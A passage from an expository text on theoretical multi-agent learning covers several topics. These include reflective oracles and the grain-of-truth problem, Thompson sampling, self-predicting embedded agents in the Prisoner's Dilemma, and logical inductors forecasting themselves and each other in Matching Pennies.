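2. **Mixing them.** Give each strategy a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and call the mixture ζ. A program can use the oracle to estimate any strategy's probabilities without running the strategy. It can therefore carry out ζ, so ζ is in the class. ζ is also dominant, which means that it gives every sequence of moves at least w times the probability that a strategy with weight w gives it.
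3. **Replying to the mixture.** A player that believes its opponents use ζ can estimate the expected payoff of each action to any precision, since rounds far in the future count for very little. Estimates cannot settle an exact tie, so the player leaves the final comparison to the oracle, as the agents in the one-round games did. This best reply is again a program with access to the oracle, so it is in the class and ζ gives it positive weight.

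Many authors prefer to give shorter programs more weight. A program can approximate such weights only from below, and they may add up to less than 1, so the mixture needs scaling up. Wyeth and colleagues do this with a program that queries the oracle about its own completed probabilities and uses the answers to scale the mixture. The result is still dominant, even if it is not exactly a weighted average.

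If every player believes that the others use ζ and plays a best reply in the class, each has a grain of truth about the others, without needing to know that they are Bayesian. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), likewise states that a Bayesian agent can have a grain of truth about an environment that contains other, equally powerful Bayesian agents.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that the players approach equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up playing approximately as if they tossed fair coins. They do this because the strategy inside the class randomises when the oracle does. Although a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply, that reply may be outside the class.

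### How the class avoids the impossibility results

The class meets most of Nachbar's conditions but not the one about deterministic strategies. Wyeth and colleagues prove this with a strategy that works through the list of programs. In round t, it queries the oracle about whether program number t is more likely to play heads or tails after the moves so far, and it plays the opposite. If program t is deterministic, this strategy gives probability 0 to the move that program makes in round t, so no deterministic strategy in the class stays within the moves that this one might make. The strategy is itself on the list, and when its own number comes up, it queries the oracle about itself. Like the contrary machine that queries the oracle about its own output, it then plays heads with probability exactly 1/2.

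The conflict with Foster and Young disappears for a different reason. There are only countably many programs, so the players' payoffs cannot be arbitrary real numbers, and the oracle can make expected payoffs exactly equal. It can do this because ζ includes programs that sometimes never stop, and the oracle determines how their missing probability is divided.

Suppose Matcher forecasts with ζ, and Evader asks the oracle whether Matcher's probability for heads is above 1/2 and plays the opposite. Whenever the probability is not exactly 1/2, Evader is certain to make the move Matcher considers less likely, so Matcher's loss in that round is more than 1 bit. Evader's strategy is in the class. If its weight in ζ is 2⁻²⁰, Matcher's expected excess loss is at most 20 bits, so the expected number of rounds with a forecast other than 1/2 is at most 20. In every other round, Matcher's forecast is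 1/2 and Evader's move can be random.

This answer to Foster and Young is sound but covers few of their games. Under their continuous distribution, the payoffs that a program can compute have total probability 0. Foster and Young's theorem can therefore hold for almost all payoffs while Wyeth and colleagues' theorem holds for the exceptions, which include any payoffs that a programmer could write into software.

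The solution is also largely consistent with Nachbar's argument that players need some agreement before they begin to learn, since a shared oracle gives them a great deal of it. Players with different reflective oracles would complete the same programs in different ways and could have different classes of strategies. One player's best reply might then have no weight in the other's prior.

### When the players do not know the game

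Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that players know their own payoffs and play the same game repeatedly. Wyeth and colleagues also prove a theorem without these assumptions, but its players are not fully Bayesian.

| | Known game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the game | One game repeated forever | Any computable game, as one infinite sequence of moves and observations |
| What a player knows at first | Its own payoffs, and that it will see every move | Neither the rules nor whether other players exist |
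| How it chooses | Best reply to its beliefs | Thompson sampling |
| Result | Almost surely, play eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium | The probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1 |

A Bayesian player may never learn an unknown game because some experiments look too risky. Suppose button A pays 0.5 in every round, while the first press of button B fixes the payoff at either 1 or 0 forever. If the player assigns a probability of 0.4 to the payoff of 1, B's expected payoff is 0.4 a round, so the player always presses A. Its beliefs about B never change, even if B would have paid 1.

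Thompson sampling makes the player explore. The player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as though that hypothesis were certain, then updates its beliefs and draws again. In the example, each draw has a 40% chance of making it press B. The player must follow each hypothesis long enough for the results to matter. Wyeth and colleagues set this period by how quickly later rewards lose value, so that it contains a required share of the total value. If each round counts for 90% of the one before, for example, the first 22 rounds contain just over 90% of the total. The required share rises towards 100% over time, so the periods grow longer.

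Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, which means that the expected gap between what the player will get and the most it could still get after its past actions shrinks to 0. If B in fact leads to 0 forever, the player will eventually press it, and its strategy then counts as optimal because no strategy can get more than 0. The convergence theorem therefore allows for players ruining their prospects while they learn.

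When the prior weights add up to 1 and are computable, Thompson sampling is in the class, so players that use it can have a grain of truth about one another. In a 2016 paper, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein focused on unknown games and proved a convergence theorem for such players. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the paper suggested that Kalai and Lehrer's conditions for known games could also be met, but did not prove this or construct the class of strategies. It also incorrectly claimed that the players would have to know that the others are Bayesian.

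### No usable error bound at a finite time

There are many reflective oracles, and at least one is limit-computable, which means a program can make a series of guesses that converge to the right values. We can't tell how far off any given guess is, whereas we can calculate a computable function to a chosen accuracy, such as within 0.01.

Whether a program ever stops is a simple example. One can guess "no" while the program runs and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right. But if the program is still running after a million steps, "no" may be correct, or the program may stop at the next step.

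If the oracle is limit-computable, the players' strategies are too, and both convergence theorems still hold. The Future of Humanity Institute's announcement presents this as a route to anytime algorithms, which give an answer whenever they are stopped. Those answers would have no usable guarantee, because the theorems apply only to the limit. If two players stop after a billion steps, their approximation of the oracle may not be reflective at all.

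No program can supply the missing error bound. If one could, an ordinary program could compute ζ's forecasts to any precision. That program could then play heads when its estimate of the forecast for heads was below 1/2 and tails otherwise, so ζ would never give the actual move a probability much above 1/2. But this strategy would be computable, so ζ would have to learn to predict it, which is a contradiction.

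### Predicting only part of an opponent's behaviour

An opponent may follow a rule in only some rounds. Suppose Evader repeats its previous move in every even-numbered round, but no program with the oracle could reproduce its moves in the odd-numbered rounds. Then no strategy in the class describes Evader fully, so Matcher cannot rely on a grain of truth.

Kusum's results on predicting bit sequences show that a dominant mixture still learns the rule. Its probability for the correct even-numbered move approaches 1. Ordinary Solomonoff induction, which mixes what all programs without an oracle can generate and favours shorter programs, can fail on this pattern. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved this in 2011 with a sequence whose odd-numbered bits depend on the predictor's forecasts. At infinitely many even positions, the predictor's probability for the correct bit is below 1 by at least a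 fixed amount.

Kusum's proof compares the mixture with an edited copy that follows the rule in even rounds and repeats the mixture's forecasts in odd rounds. The copy is in the class because a program with the oracle can compute the mixture's forecasts and apply the rule. The mixture's total log loss can therefore exceed the copy's by at most a fixed number of bits, which depends on the length of the rule's description. The two have equal losses in odd rounds, and the copy is always right in even rounds, so the mixture's total loss in even rounds is finite. Its forecasts in those rounds must therefore approach certainty.

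A rule can also give a range, such as a probability of heads between 0.6 and 0.8 after two tails in a row. If the opponent's actual probabilities stay within the range, the mixture's forecasts approach it almost surely, whatever else the opponent does. Kusum also bounds the expected number of rounds in which the forecast is more than 0.1 outside the range. If the description of the rule and a fixed overhead come to 20 bits, the bound is 693 rounds (20 × ln 2 ÷ 0.02). The overhead depends on the choice of mixture and coding, and Kusum gives no figure for it, so one cannot calculate the bound for an actual opponent.

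Calibration requires no rule. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, heads occurs in roughly 60% to 70% of the rounds in which it gives heads a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. Kusum proves that the mixture is calibrated in this sense in the long run on every sequence, as long as it keeps making forecasts in the range being checked. The proof gives less weight to forecasts near the ends of the range, so that a tiny change in a forecast changes its weight only slightly.

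This guarantee holds even for an Evader that reads the mixture's exact forecast and plays heads only when the forecast for heads is below 1/2. If the forecasts kept falling between 0.3 and 0.4, Evader would play heads in all of those rounds, which would contradict calibration. The same reasoning applies to any range bounded away from 1/2, so the forecasts approach 1/2 and Evader plays heads in about half of the rounds. Yet a Matcher that plays heads when the forecast is at least 1/2, and tails otherwise, loses every round, while one that tosses a fair coin instead wins about half. This Evader is outside the class because no program can use the oracle to tell whether a probability is exactly 1/2 or very slightly below.

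## Agents that predict their own actions along with everyone else's

The Bayesian players in repeated games have beliefs about their opponents but need none about themselves. When such a player considers a move, it treats the move as an input from outside its model of the world. This is awkward in mutual prediction, because the opponent's behaviour depends on a forecast of the player, so the player is part of what it has to predict. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google study self-predicting agents, which use a single model to forecast their own future actions along with the rest of the world. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose.

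### AIXI and a version that predicts itself

The work builds on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its prior covers every environment a program can generate, with more weight on simpler ones, and it updates by Bayes' rule. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward. No program can do this exactly, so *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents AIXI as a gold standard for practical programs to approximate. For the same reason, AIXI is not among the environments it considers, so two AIXI agents that meet have no grain of truth about each other unless they use something like a reflective oracle.

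In 2023, Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which replaces the search through all plans with a prediction of its own behaviour. It keeps a second mixture, over policies (rules that give the probability of each action after each history), which it updates on the actions it has taken. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards behave as the mixture predicts. At first it plans one step ahead. Once the mixture has learned to predict one-step planning, adding another step has the effect of planning two steps ahead, and so on.

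It is less clear that this process ends in behaviour as good as AIXI's. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) notes that the convergence result requires suitable assumptions and enough exploration by the agent. One assumption is that the mixture gives weight to Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt et al. did not prove this, but Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. each later used reflective oracles to build a class of policies for which it holds.

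Another assumption limits how much worse the self-model's plans can be after an action that the agent would not normally take. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption holds except in exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this for the standard simplicity prior. With some choices of the programming language that defines simplicity, Self-AIXI never approaches the best reply to its own beliefs, even in an environment that an ordinary program can generate. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) suggests making Self-AIXI take a random action with a small fixed probability, and proves that the modified agent becomes approximately optimal without the disputed assumptions.

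Self-AIXI's two mixtures are separate. Its rewards and observations change only its beliefs about the environment, and its actions change only its beliefs about itself. So even if the environment contains an exact copy of Self-AIXI, the agent learns nothing from its own action about what the copy is doing.

### From environments to universes

Meulemans and colleagues combine the two mixtures. They define a universe as a rule that generates the entire sequence of actions and percepts, so a universe includes the agent. An embedded Bayesian agent has a prior over universes and updates it on both its actions and its percepts.

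Suppose an agent is about to play one round with another agent, and each will either cooperate or defect. The agent does not yet know its own choice and considers both options equally likely. It also thinks there is a 60% chance that the other agent is a copy of itself, which will make the same choice, and a 40% chance that the two are unrelated.

| Universe | Prior if the agents are certainly unrelated | Prior with a 60% chance of a copy |
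|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Only this agent cooperates | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Only the other agent cooperates | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Both defect | 0.25 | 0.40 |

With either prior, the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the other agent cooperating. If it cooperates itself, it rules out the two universes in which it defects. With the second prior, its probability that the other also cooperates then rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. If it defects, the probability falls to 0.2. With the first prior, the probability stays at 0.5 in both cases. Neither action causes the other in any of the four universes. The actions are connected only through the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in, and Meulemans and colleagues call beliefs with such a connection coupled.

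The agent evaluates each action using the probabilities it would have after taking that action, which makes it an evidential agent. It also needs to give positive probability to every possible history, including those with actions it will reject, because conditioning on an event of probability 0 is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues call this requirement a grain of uncertainty.

Coupled beliefs can also speed up learning. An agent's total excess log loss is at most −log₂ of the prior probability of the actual universe. If both agents cooperate, this bound is 1.3 bits with the coupled prior and 2 bits with the uncoupled one. If only one cooperates, the bounds are 3.3 and 2 bits respectively. Meulemans and colleagues prove that coupled beliefs predict at least as well on average, but they weight the average by the coupled prior itself, so the result is reassuring only to someone who already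 finds that prior reasonable.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let q be the probability that the other agent's action matches this agent's, whichever action this agent takes. Its expected payoffs are:

- 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q from cooperating
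- 1q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q from defecting

Cooperation is better when 3q > 5 − 4q, or q > 5/7 (about 0.714). In the example above, q is 0.8, so the agent expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting, and it cooperates. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and it is 3/4 for the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 that Meulemans and colleagues use.

An evidential agent cooperates only if its own action makes a large enough difference to its forecast of what the other will do. Suppose the agent expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.95 if it cooperates itself and 0.8 if it defects. Cooperating is then worth 2.85 and defecting 4.2, so the agent defects despite being confident that the other will cooperate.

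When a causal agent compares its options, it assigns the same probability to the other agent's cooperation whichever action it is considering, so it defects even against an agent it knows is a copy of itself. In a repeated game, it may still update that probability on what it observes.

### Finding out that the other player is a copy

Two copies may not know that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues consider a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, in which each player cares only about the current round. Both players have the same prior, under which the other is an identical copy with probability α and otherwise has a policy drawn independently from a large class of deterministic policies. The players are in fact copies, so they always make the same move.

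With these payoffs, cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting if the other player is a copy, and 1 point less if it is unrelated. Each player therefore cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

Suppose α is 0.1, so both players begin by defecting. Each shared defection is evidence that they are copies, because an unrelated player might have cooperated. Suppose also that a random policy has a 2% chance of defecting forever against a defector, and that in each round, half of the other policies that have not yet cooperated do so. The probability of a copy then rises from 10% to 18%, 30%, 44% and 58% over four rounds, and both players cooperate from round 5 onward.

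If α is only 0.01, the probability each player assigns to facing a copy of itself never rises above 34%, because an unrelated player that always defects would produce the same history. Both players defect forever, predicting each other's every move without learning that they are copies.

The player with α = 0.1 would also cooperate in round 5 against an unrelated player that always defects. It would lose only 1 point, because the copy hypothesis predicts the other player's move exactly, and the player would give it up permanently after one mismatch. A hypothesis that the other player is merely similar would survive more losses.

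### Equilibria for agents with coupled beliefs

The test for a Nash equilibrium assumes that if one player deviated, the others' strategies would stay the same. Embedded agents reject this assumption, so Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best reply to its own model of the universe, and that model gives the correct probabilities for what actually happens. In the approximate version, the model's probabilities may be wrong by up to ε.

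An embedded equilibrium replaces each agent's private beliefs about deviations with a common standard, the dependency distribution, which specifies what the other agents would do if one agent took an action that its policy never takes. For example, if a developer trains several agents with shared parameters, any change to one changes them all. The policies form an embedded equilibrium if no agent would gain by deviating, given the responses specified by the dependency distribution.

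| Equilibrium | What an agent assumes about others if it deviates | Can both players cooperate in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Their strategies stay the same | No |
| Embedded | They respond as the dependency distribution specifies | Yes, if it makes their actions match |
| Subjective embedded | They respond as its own model predicts | Yes, if each believes that their actions match |

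Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a dependency distribution in which the other agents do not respond, and every embedded equilibrium is a subjective equilibrium. Neither statement holds in reverse. Subjective equilibria can produce patterns of play that no embedded equilibrium produces. In the games that Kalai and Lehrer studied, by contrast, subjective equilibria always produce the same play as some Nash equilibrium.

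The convergence theorem applies to infinitely repeated games in which the players see every move and know their own payoffs. Each player must make a best reply to its model, and the model must have a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth about the actual universe. Then, for every positive ε, there is a time after which the players' policies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the remaining game, with probability above 1 − ε. If all the players have the same model, their play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. If their beliefs are not coupled, the theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's result on convergence to approximate Nash equilibrium.

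Giving these agents a prior with a grain of truth is harder than it is for ordinary Bayesian players, because the actual universe contains the agent, and the agent's policy depends on its prior. Changing the prior to include the actual universe can therefore change the universe it needs to include.

### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem in two ways. The first extends the reflective oracle to universes. The second is a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that mixes all universes whose programs can consult the predictor itself.

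The programs consult the mixture through an oracle. A query consists of a history, a possible next bit b and a number p, and it tests whether the mixture gives b a probability above p after that history. Like a reflective oracle, this oracle returns 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

To claim that such an oracle exists is to claim that a fixed point exists, because the oracle's answers affect what the programs do, and the programs' behaviour determines the mixture and therefore which answers are correct. Suppose a program with 30% of the weight asks whether the mixture gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. The other programs ignore the oracle and on average output 1 with probability 0.6. The mixture's probability for 1 would be 0.42 if the oracle always returned 1 and 0.72 if it always returned 0, so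 either answer would be wrong. The oracle must instead return 1 with probability 11/15, which makes the mixture's probability exactly 1/2.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle exists for any prior whose weights a program can approximate from below. They leave open whether each such prior has only one consistent oracle.

| | Reflective oracle | Oracle of the reflective universal inductor |
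|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about | The output of any one program | The forecasts of the whole mixture |
| Programs that never produce the next output | It divides their missing probability between the possible outputs | Their missing probability adds nothing to the mixture |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Queries | Unlimited | Each program must fix a limit before each output |
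| Planning | Infinitely far ahead | A finite number of steps, which may grow over time |

The inductor is closer to ordinary Solomonoff induction and to a trained prediction model, which other programs can also consult for forecasts. Its restrictions are strong, though, because agents that share a prior already agree on a lot before they meet. In both constructions, all the agents must also consult the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues describe the result as "precomputed consistency" and leave agents without a common oracle to future work.

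### Does a simplicity prior favour similar agents?

So far the chance of a copy has been an assumption. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it follows from Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Suppose the shortest program for an agent is 100 bits long. A universe that also contains a different agent with an equally long program takes about 200 bits to describe, while a universe with a second copy takes about 100, plus a few for the instruction to copy. If each extra bit halves a universe's weight, the universe with the copy gets roughly 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight.

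They also prove that the prior is coupled whatever programming language defines simplicity, and that the coupling can be made as strong as one likes by choosing the policy and environment. The proof uses the fact that a policy and an environment may share a long subroutine, which a description of the whole universe needs to include only once.

The factor of 2¹⁰⁰ overstates the strength of the argument, because it compares the copy with only one alternative. There are up to 2¹⁰⁰ different 100-bit programs for the second agent, and together they can have about as much weight as the copy. A simplicity prior therefore ensures that α is not negligible, but the size of α depends on details such as how many bits the instruction to copy takes. The policy of always defecting is also very simple, so it has considerable weight too. If it has too much, agents can end up like the two copies that defected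 forever.

Coupling can also favour defection. An opponent that always does the opposite of the agent is about as easy to describe as a copy of the agent. If the agent expected to meet such an opponent, its own cooperation would be evidence that the opponent was defecting.

### Beliefs that experience never tests

An agent that always cooperates never sees how the other agent would respond to its defection. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent might be almost certain that both will cooperate, giving probability 0.003 to a universe in which both defect this time and 0.001 to one in which it alone defects. If it defected, it would expect the other to defect with probability 3/4, so its expected payoff would be 2. It cooperates because the expected payoff from cooperating is nearly 3. If the two small probabilities were swapped, the expected payoff from defecting would be 4 and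 the agent would defect. Past rounds cannot show which assignment of probabilities is right if both universes contain the same past cooperation.

Beliefs about similarity can therefore be stable even when they are wrong. If two unrelated agents are each convinced that the other will match them, both cooperate and see the match they expected, so neither discovers that the other would have cooperated anyway. Meulemans and colleagues also describe an agent with causal beliefs that cooperates because it thinks its move makes the other player copy it. This belief is false, since the players move simultaneously, but two such agents can cooperate forever without finding out.

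The problem is worse when agents do not know how their rewards arise. In that setting, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies in any environment is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. An agent might believe that any change in its behaviour would reduce its rewards to nothing, so it never changes and never learns otherwise. Self-prediction can also keep an agent from changing, because the agent may treat its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. The theorem proves that such beliefs exist but does not show that a reasonable prior would lead to them.

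Meulemans and colleagues propose adapting exploration methods such as Thompson sampling. However, if random exploration makes an agent defect, a copy that randomizes independently will probably still cooperate. The agent then learns that its copy does not match random defections, which is poor evidence about whether the copy would match deliberate ones.

### The causal theorist's objection

A causal decision theorist can accept every forecast in the example with a 60% chance of a copy and still defect. Cooperating would be evidence that the other agent will cooperate, but it would not cause the other agent to do so.

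Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal reasoning suits an agent that is separate from the system it models, because such an agent intervenes from outside and should treat its action as an intervention. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe, and they argue that ignoring the evidence it provides leads to worse predictions and worse results. For example, two copies of an evidential agent get 3 each, while two copies of a causal agent get 1 each.

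Self-prediction does not settle which decision theory an agent uses. A causal agent can have the same model of the universe and correctly predict that it and its copy will both defect. It differs only in which probability it uses to choose an action. Wyeth and colleagues note something similar about Self-AIXI, which becomes a kind of one-step causal decision theorist under one definition of an action's value.

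The point about results is stronger, but only for agents that are actually alike. If an evidential agent mistakes a causal agent for a copy of itself, the causal agent gets 5 and the evidential agent gets 0.

A third theory, functional decision theory, tells an agent to choose as if it were selecting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs. This also leads to cooperation with copies, but the agent has to consider what would follow if a deterministic program gave an output it does not give, and nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of this. Meulemans and colleagues instead use their agent's uncertainty about its own policy. This approach becomes fragile as the agent grows more certain of its policy, because what it expects from the rejected action then depends on very small probabilities, such as 0.003 and 0.001.

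### What the theory claims about foundation models

Foundation models, such as language models, are large neural networks trained on broad collections of data. Meulemans and colleagues see them as a practical counterpart to the mixture over universes, because a model that predicts the next piece of a sequence can predict an agent's actions and its observations in the same way. Many AI agents also run on the same model, and this common origin makes one agent's choice informative about another's. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that large numbers of agents might coordinate with little communication if they are aware of this similarity.

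The paper acknowledges a gap between this suggestion and its theorems. Its ideal agents update by exact Bayesian inference over one unbroken history, whereas developers train foundation models by gradually adjusting them on batches of separate sequences. It is an open problem whether such training can approximate Bayesian prediction from a simplicity prior. Any practical version will probably lack a grain of truth. The convergence theorems also do not cover agents that choose by written chains of reasoning, as many language models do.

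Agents that run on the same model usually have different instructions and information, so they are not exact copies. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an evidential agent cooperates only if it assigns a probability above 5/7 to the other agent making the same choice. The theory does not indicate whether two such agents would assign a probability that high.

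## Logical inductors forecasting themselves and each other

No program can fully reproduce a reflective oracle or the reflective universal inductor. But *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a forecaster that is an ordinary program. It assigns probabilities to logical sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities and about what other programs will do, and revises these probabilities every day.

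Such a program cannot be coherent. If Evader's source code makes it play heads, "Evader plays heads" follows from arithmetic, and a coherent forecaster must give it probability 1, just as it does "1 + 1 = 2". A real program that has the code may still take a long time to compute what the code does. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace coherence with a weaker requirement on how probabilities change over time.

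### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

The requirement treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false, and a probability of 0.7 means anyone can buy or sell the share for 70 cents. A theorem prover publishes a list of theorems that grows from day to day.

A trader is a program that places orders in this market. On day n it produces a strategy, a formula that turns the prices up to and including day n into numbers of shares to buy or sell. Traders must be efficient, meaning the time they take to write the strategy grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Their strategies must also be continuous, so a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in the order.

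Shares in unproved sentences have no settled value, so a trader's net worth is a range covering every way of making the sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A logical inductor is a computable series of daily prices that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then and gains 50 cents every day after that. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If someone has proved that at least one of two sentences is true, a trader can buy ten shares of each, at 20 and 30 cents, for a total of $5, and together the shares are worth at least $10.

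*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) sketches why the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever. The limiting prices are coherent, although no single day's prices can be.

### Why consistent prices exist each day

The inductor has to set today's prices by anticipating orders that depend on those prices. One example is a single-day version of the probabilistic liar, the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 0.5". A trader that buys a share when the price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise would win at any price, like the opponent who bets against Alice. The continuity rule excludes this trader because its order jumps from buying to selling at 0.5. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another makes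 no trade at some price in between.

With many sentences at once, the argument requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous rule that maps a closed, bounded and convex set into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The rule here adds the trader's order for each sentence to its price, counting sales as negative, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. If the price is 0.3 and the trader wants to buy 0.2 shares, the new price is 0.5. At a fixed point, the trader places no order for a sentence, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, and none of these can make a profit.

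Each day's strategy mentions only finitely many sentences, and an approximate fixed point is good enough. A program can therefore try lists of rational prices until it finds one that limits the trader's possible gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which keeps the total gain to at most $1. To handle every efficient trader, the algorithm gives each a limited budget and merges their strategies into one large trader, which includes more of them each day. Christiano's fixed point could not be found by such a search, because it had to be exact and cover infinitely many sentences at once.

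### The daily liar

For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.5". A continuous trader can buy 0.5 − x shares of χₙ when the price is x, which means selling when x is above 0.5.

| Price of χₙ on day n | Order | Is χₙ true? | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | buys 0.20 shares | yes | $0.14 |
| 0.40 | buys 0.10 shares | yes | $0.06 |
| 0.49 | buys 0.01 shares | yes | $0.0051 |
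| 0.50 | none | no | $0 |
| 0.60 | sells 0.10 shares | no | $0.06 |

If the price were at least 0.1 away from 0.5 on infinitely many days, the trader could gain at least 6 cents each time. A share has no definite value until the theorem prover reaches the sentence, so the trader has to keep its unsettled bets within a budget. But it can bet again after earlier bets pay out, and its gains would then have no limit. The same argument works for any distance smaller than 0.1, so the price converges to 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the corresponding result for every rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

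χₙ costs about 50 cents, which seems odd because its truth depends only on its own price. If the price is 0.4999999, χₙ is true, and anyone who reads the price exactly can tell. Traders cannot make much use of this, because a continuous strategy treats 0.4999999 and 0.5000001 almost alike. A trader can react more sharply as the days go by, but the price then has to be even closer to 0.5.

The price also has to fall on both sides of 0.5. If it were always slightly below 0.5, every χₙ would be true, and a trader could buy a share each day for about 50 cents and collect $1. The proportion of true sentences therefore keeps returning arbitrarily close to 1/2. After day n, a program with enough time can compute that day's price, so later prices of χₙ converge to 0 or 1.

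An Evader that acted on the liar sentence in Christiano's logic played tails in every round against a forecast of 1/2. An Evader that plays heads exactly when χₙ is true plays both heads and tails against a logical inductor, and the proportion of heads keeps returning to 1/2.

### What an inductor knows about itself

The self-knowledge theorem covers any series of sentences φₙ that an efficient program can write down, one for each day. Let Pₙ(φₙ) be the price of φₙ on day n, and choose efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to 0. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

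- If Pₙ(φₙ) is between a and b and more than δₙ from both, the price of "a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b" is above 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) is outside that interval by at least δₙ, the price of the same claim is below εₙ.

The endpoints a and b may change from day to day. The weak reflection principle made Christiano's agent certain of every true claim of this form. An inductor only approaches certainty, and the theorem gives no rate at which εₙ shrinks.

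The theorem implies nothing when a price is within δₙ of an endpoint, so the liar sentence χₙ can have a price there without contradiction. The margins δₙ can shrink as fast as 2⁻ⁿ. From some day on, the price of χₙ is within 2⁻ⁿ of 0.5, because a price further away would lead to the usual liar contradiction.

An inductor also forecasts its own later prices. In the limit, its current price for a sentence equals the price it expects to give that sentence later. It also trusts its later prices, in that its current probability for a sentence, conditional on its later price being above 0.95, is about 0.95 or more.

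Liar sentences are an exception. One such sentence is true exactly when its price next month is below 0.5. The inductor gives it a probability near 0 conditional on that price being at least 0.5, because the condition contradicts the sentence. If the condition is only that the price will be extremely close to 0.5, the inductor gives the sentence a probability of about 0.5.

### Two inductors in Matching Pennies

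These theorems concern a single inductor, but they have consequences for a game between two. Suppose Matcher and Evader each run an inductor and play one round a day. Matcher plays heads if it assigns a probability of at least 0.5 to "Evader plays heads in round n". Evader plays tails if it assigns a probability of at least 0.5 to "Matcher plays heads in round n", and heads otherwise. Neither gets stuck simulating the other, because an inductor finishes computing its probabilities each day whether or not it has determined the other player's move.

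Matcher can learn any pattern in Evader's moves that an efficient program can compute, even if Evader's own program is much slower. Suppose Evader always plays heads but takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps to reach its move in round n. An efficient program can write down "Evader plays heads in round n" for each n, and each of these sentences has a proof, however long. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n then approaches 1. Matcher also learns the pattern if Evader alternates between heads and tails. If Evader's program runs forever without making a move, Matcher learns not to expect a move within any computable number of steps, even when no proof shows that the program never stops.

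Suppose instead that Evader has time to run Matcher's inductor each day and plays the opposite of Matcher's move. "Evader plays heads in round n" is then the daily liar, so Matcher's price for it converges to 0.5 by the theorem above. Matcher still loses every round, as it did when it acted on a calibrated forecast that Evader could read.

Evader can do nearly as well with its own inductor if that inductor's traders have enough time to run Matcher's program. Matcher's moves are then an efficiently computable pattern by Evader's standard. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their framework allows other definitions of efficiency, and that a looser one gives a more capable but slower inductor.

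The clearest case of equally able players is two who consult the same inductor. Let x be its price for Evader playing heads and y its price for Matcher playing heads. Suppose x stayed above 0.5 by some margin. By the self-knowledge theorem, the inductor would become nearly certain of this and therefore nearly certain that Matcher plays heads, so y would be near 1. It would then be nearly certain that Evader plays tails, so x would be near 0, which contradicts the supposition. The other cases lead to similar contradictions, so both prices converge to 0.5, the probabilities in the game's only equilibrium.

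Matcher wins when x and y are on opposite sides of 0.5. The argument does not determine how often that happens, so it does not imply that each player wins half the rounds.

Less can be proved about two separate inductors with the same standard of efficiency. Neither player's moves can follow an efficiently computable pattern forever. If Matcher's moves did, Evader would learn the pattern and eventually play the opposite in every round. Evader's moves would then follow an efficient pattern too, so Matcher would learn it and eventually win every round, which is a contradiction because both players can't win the same round.

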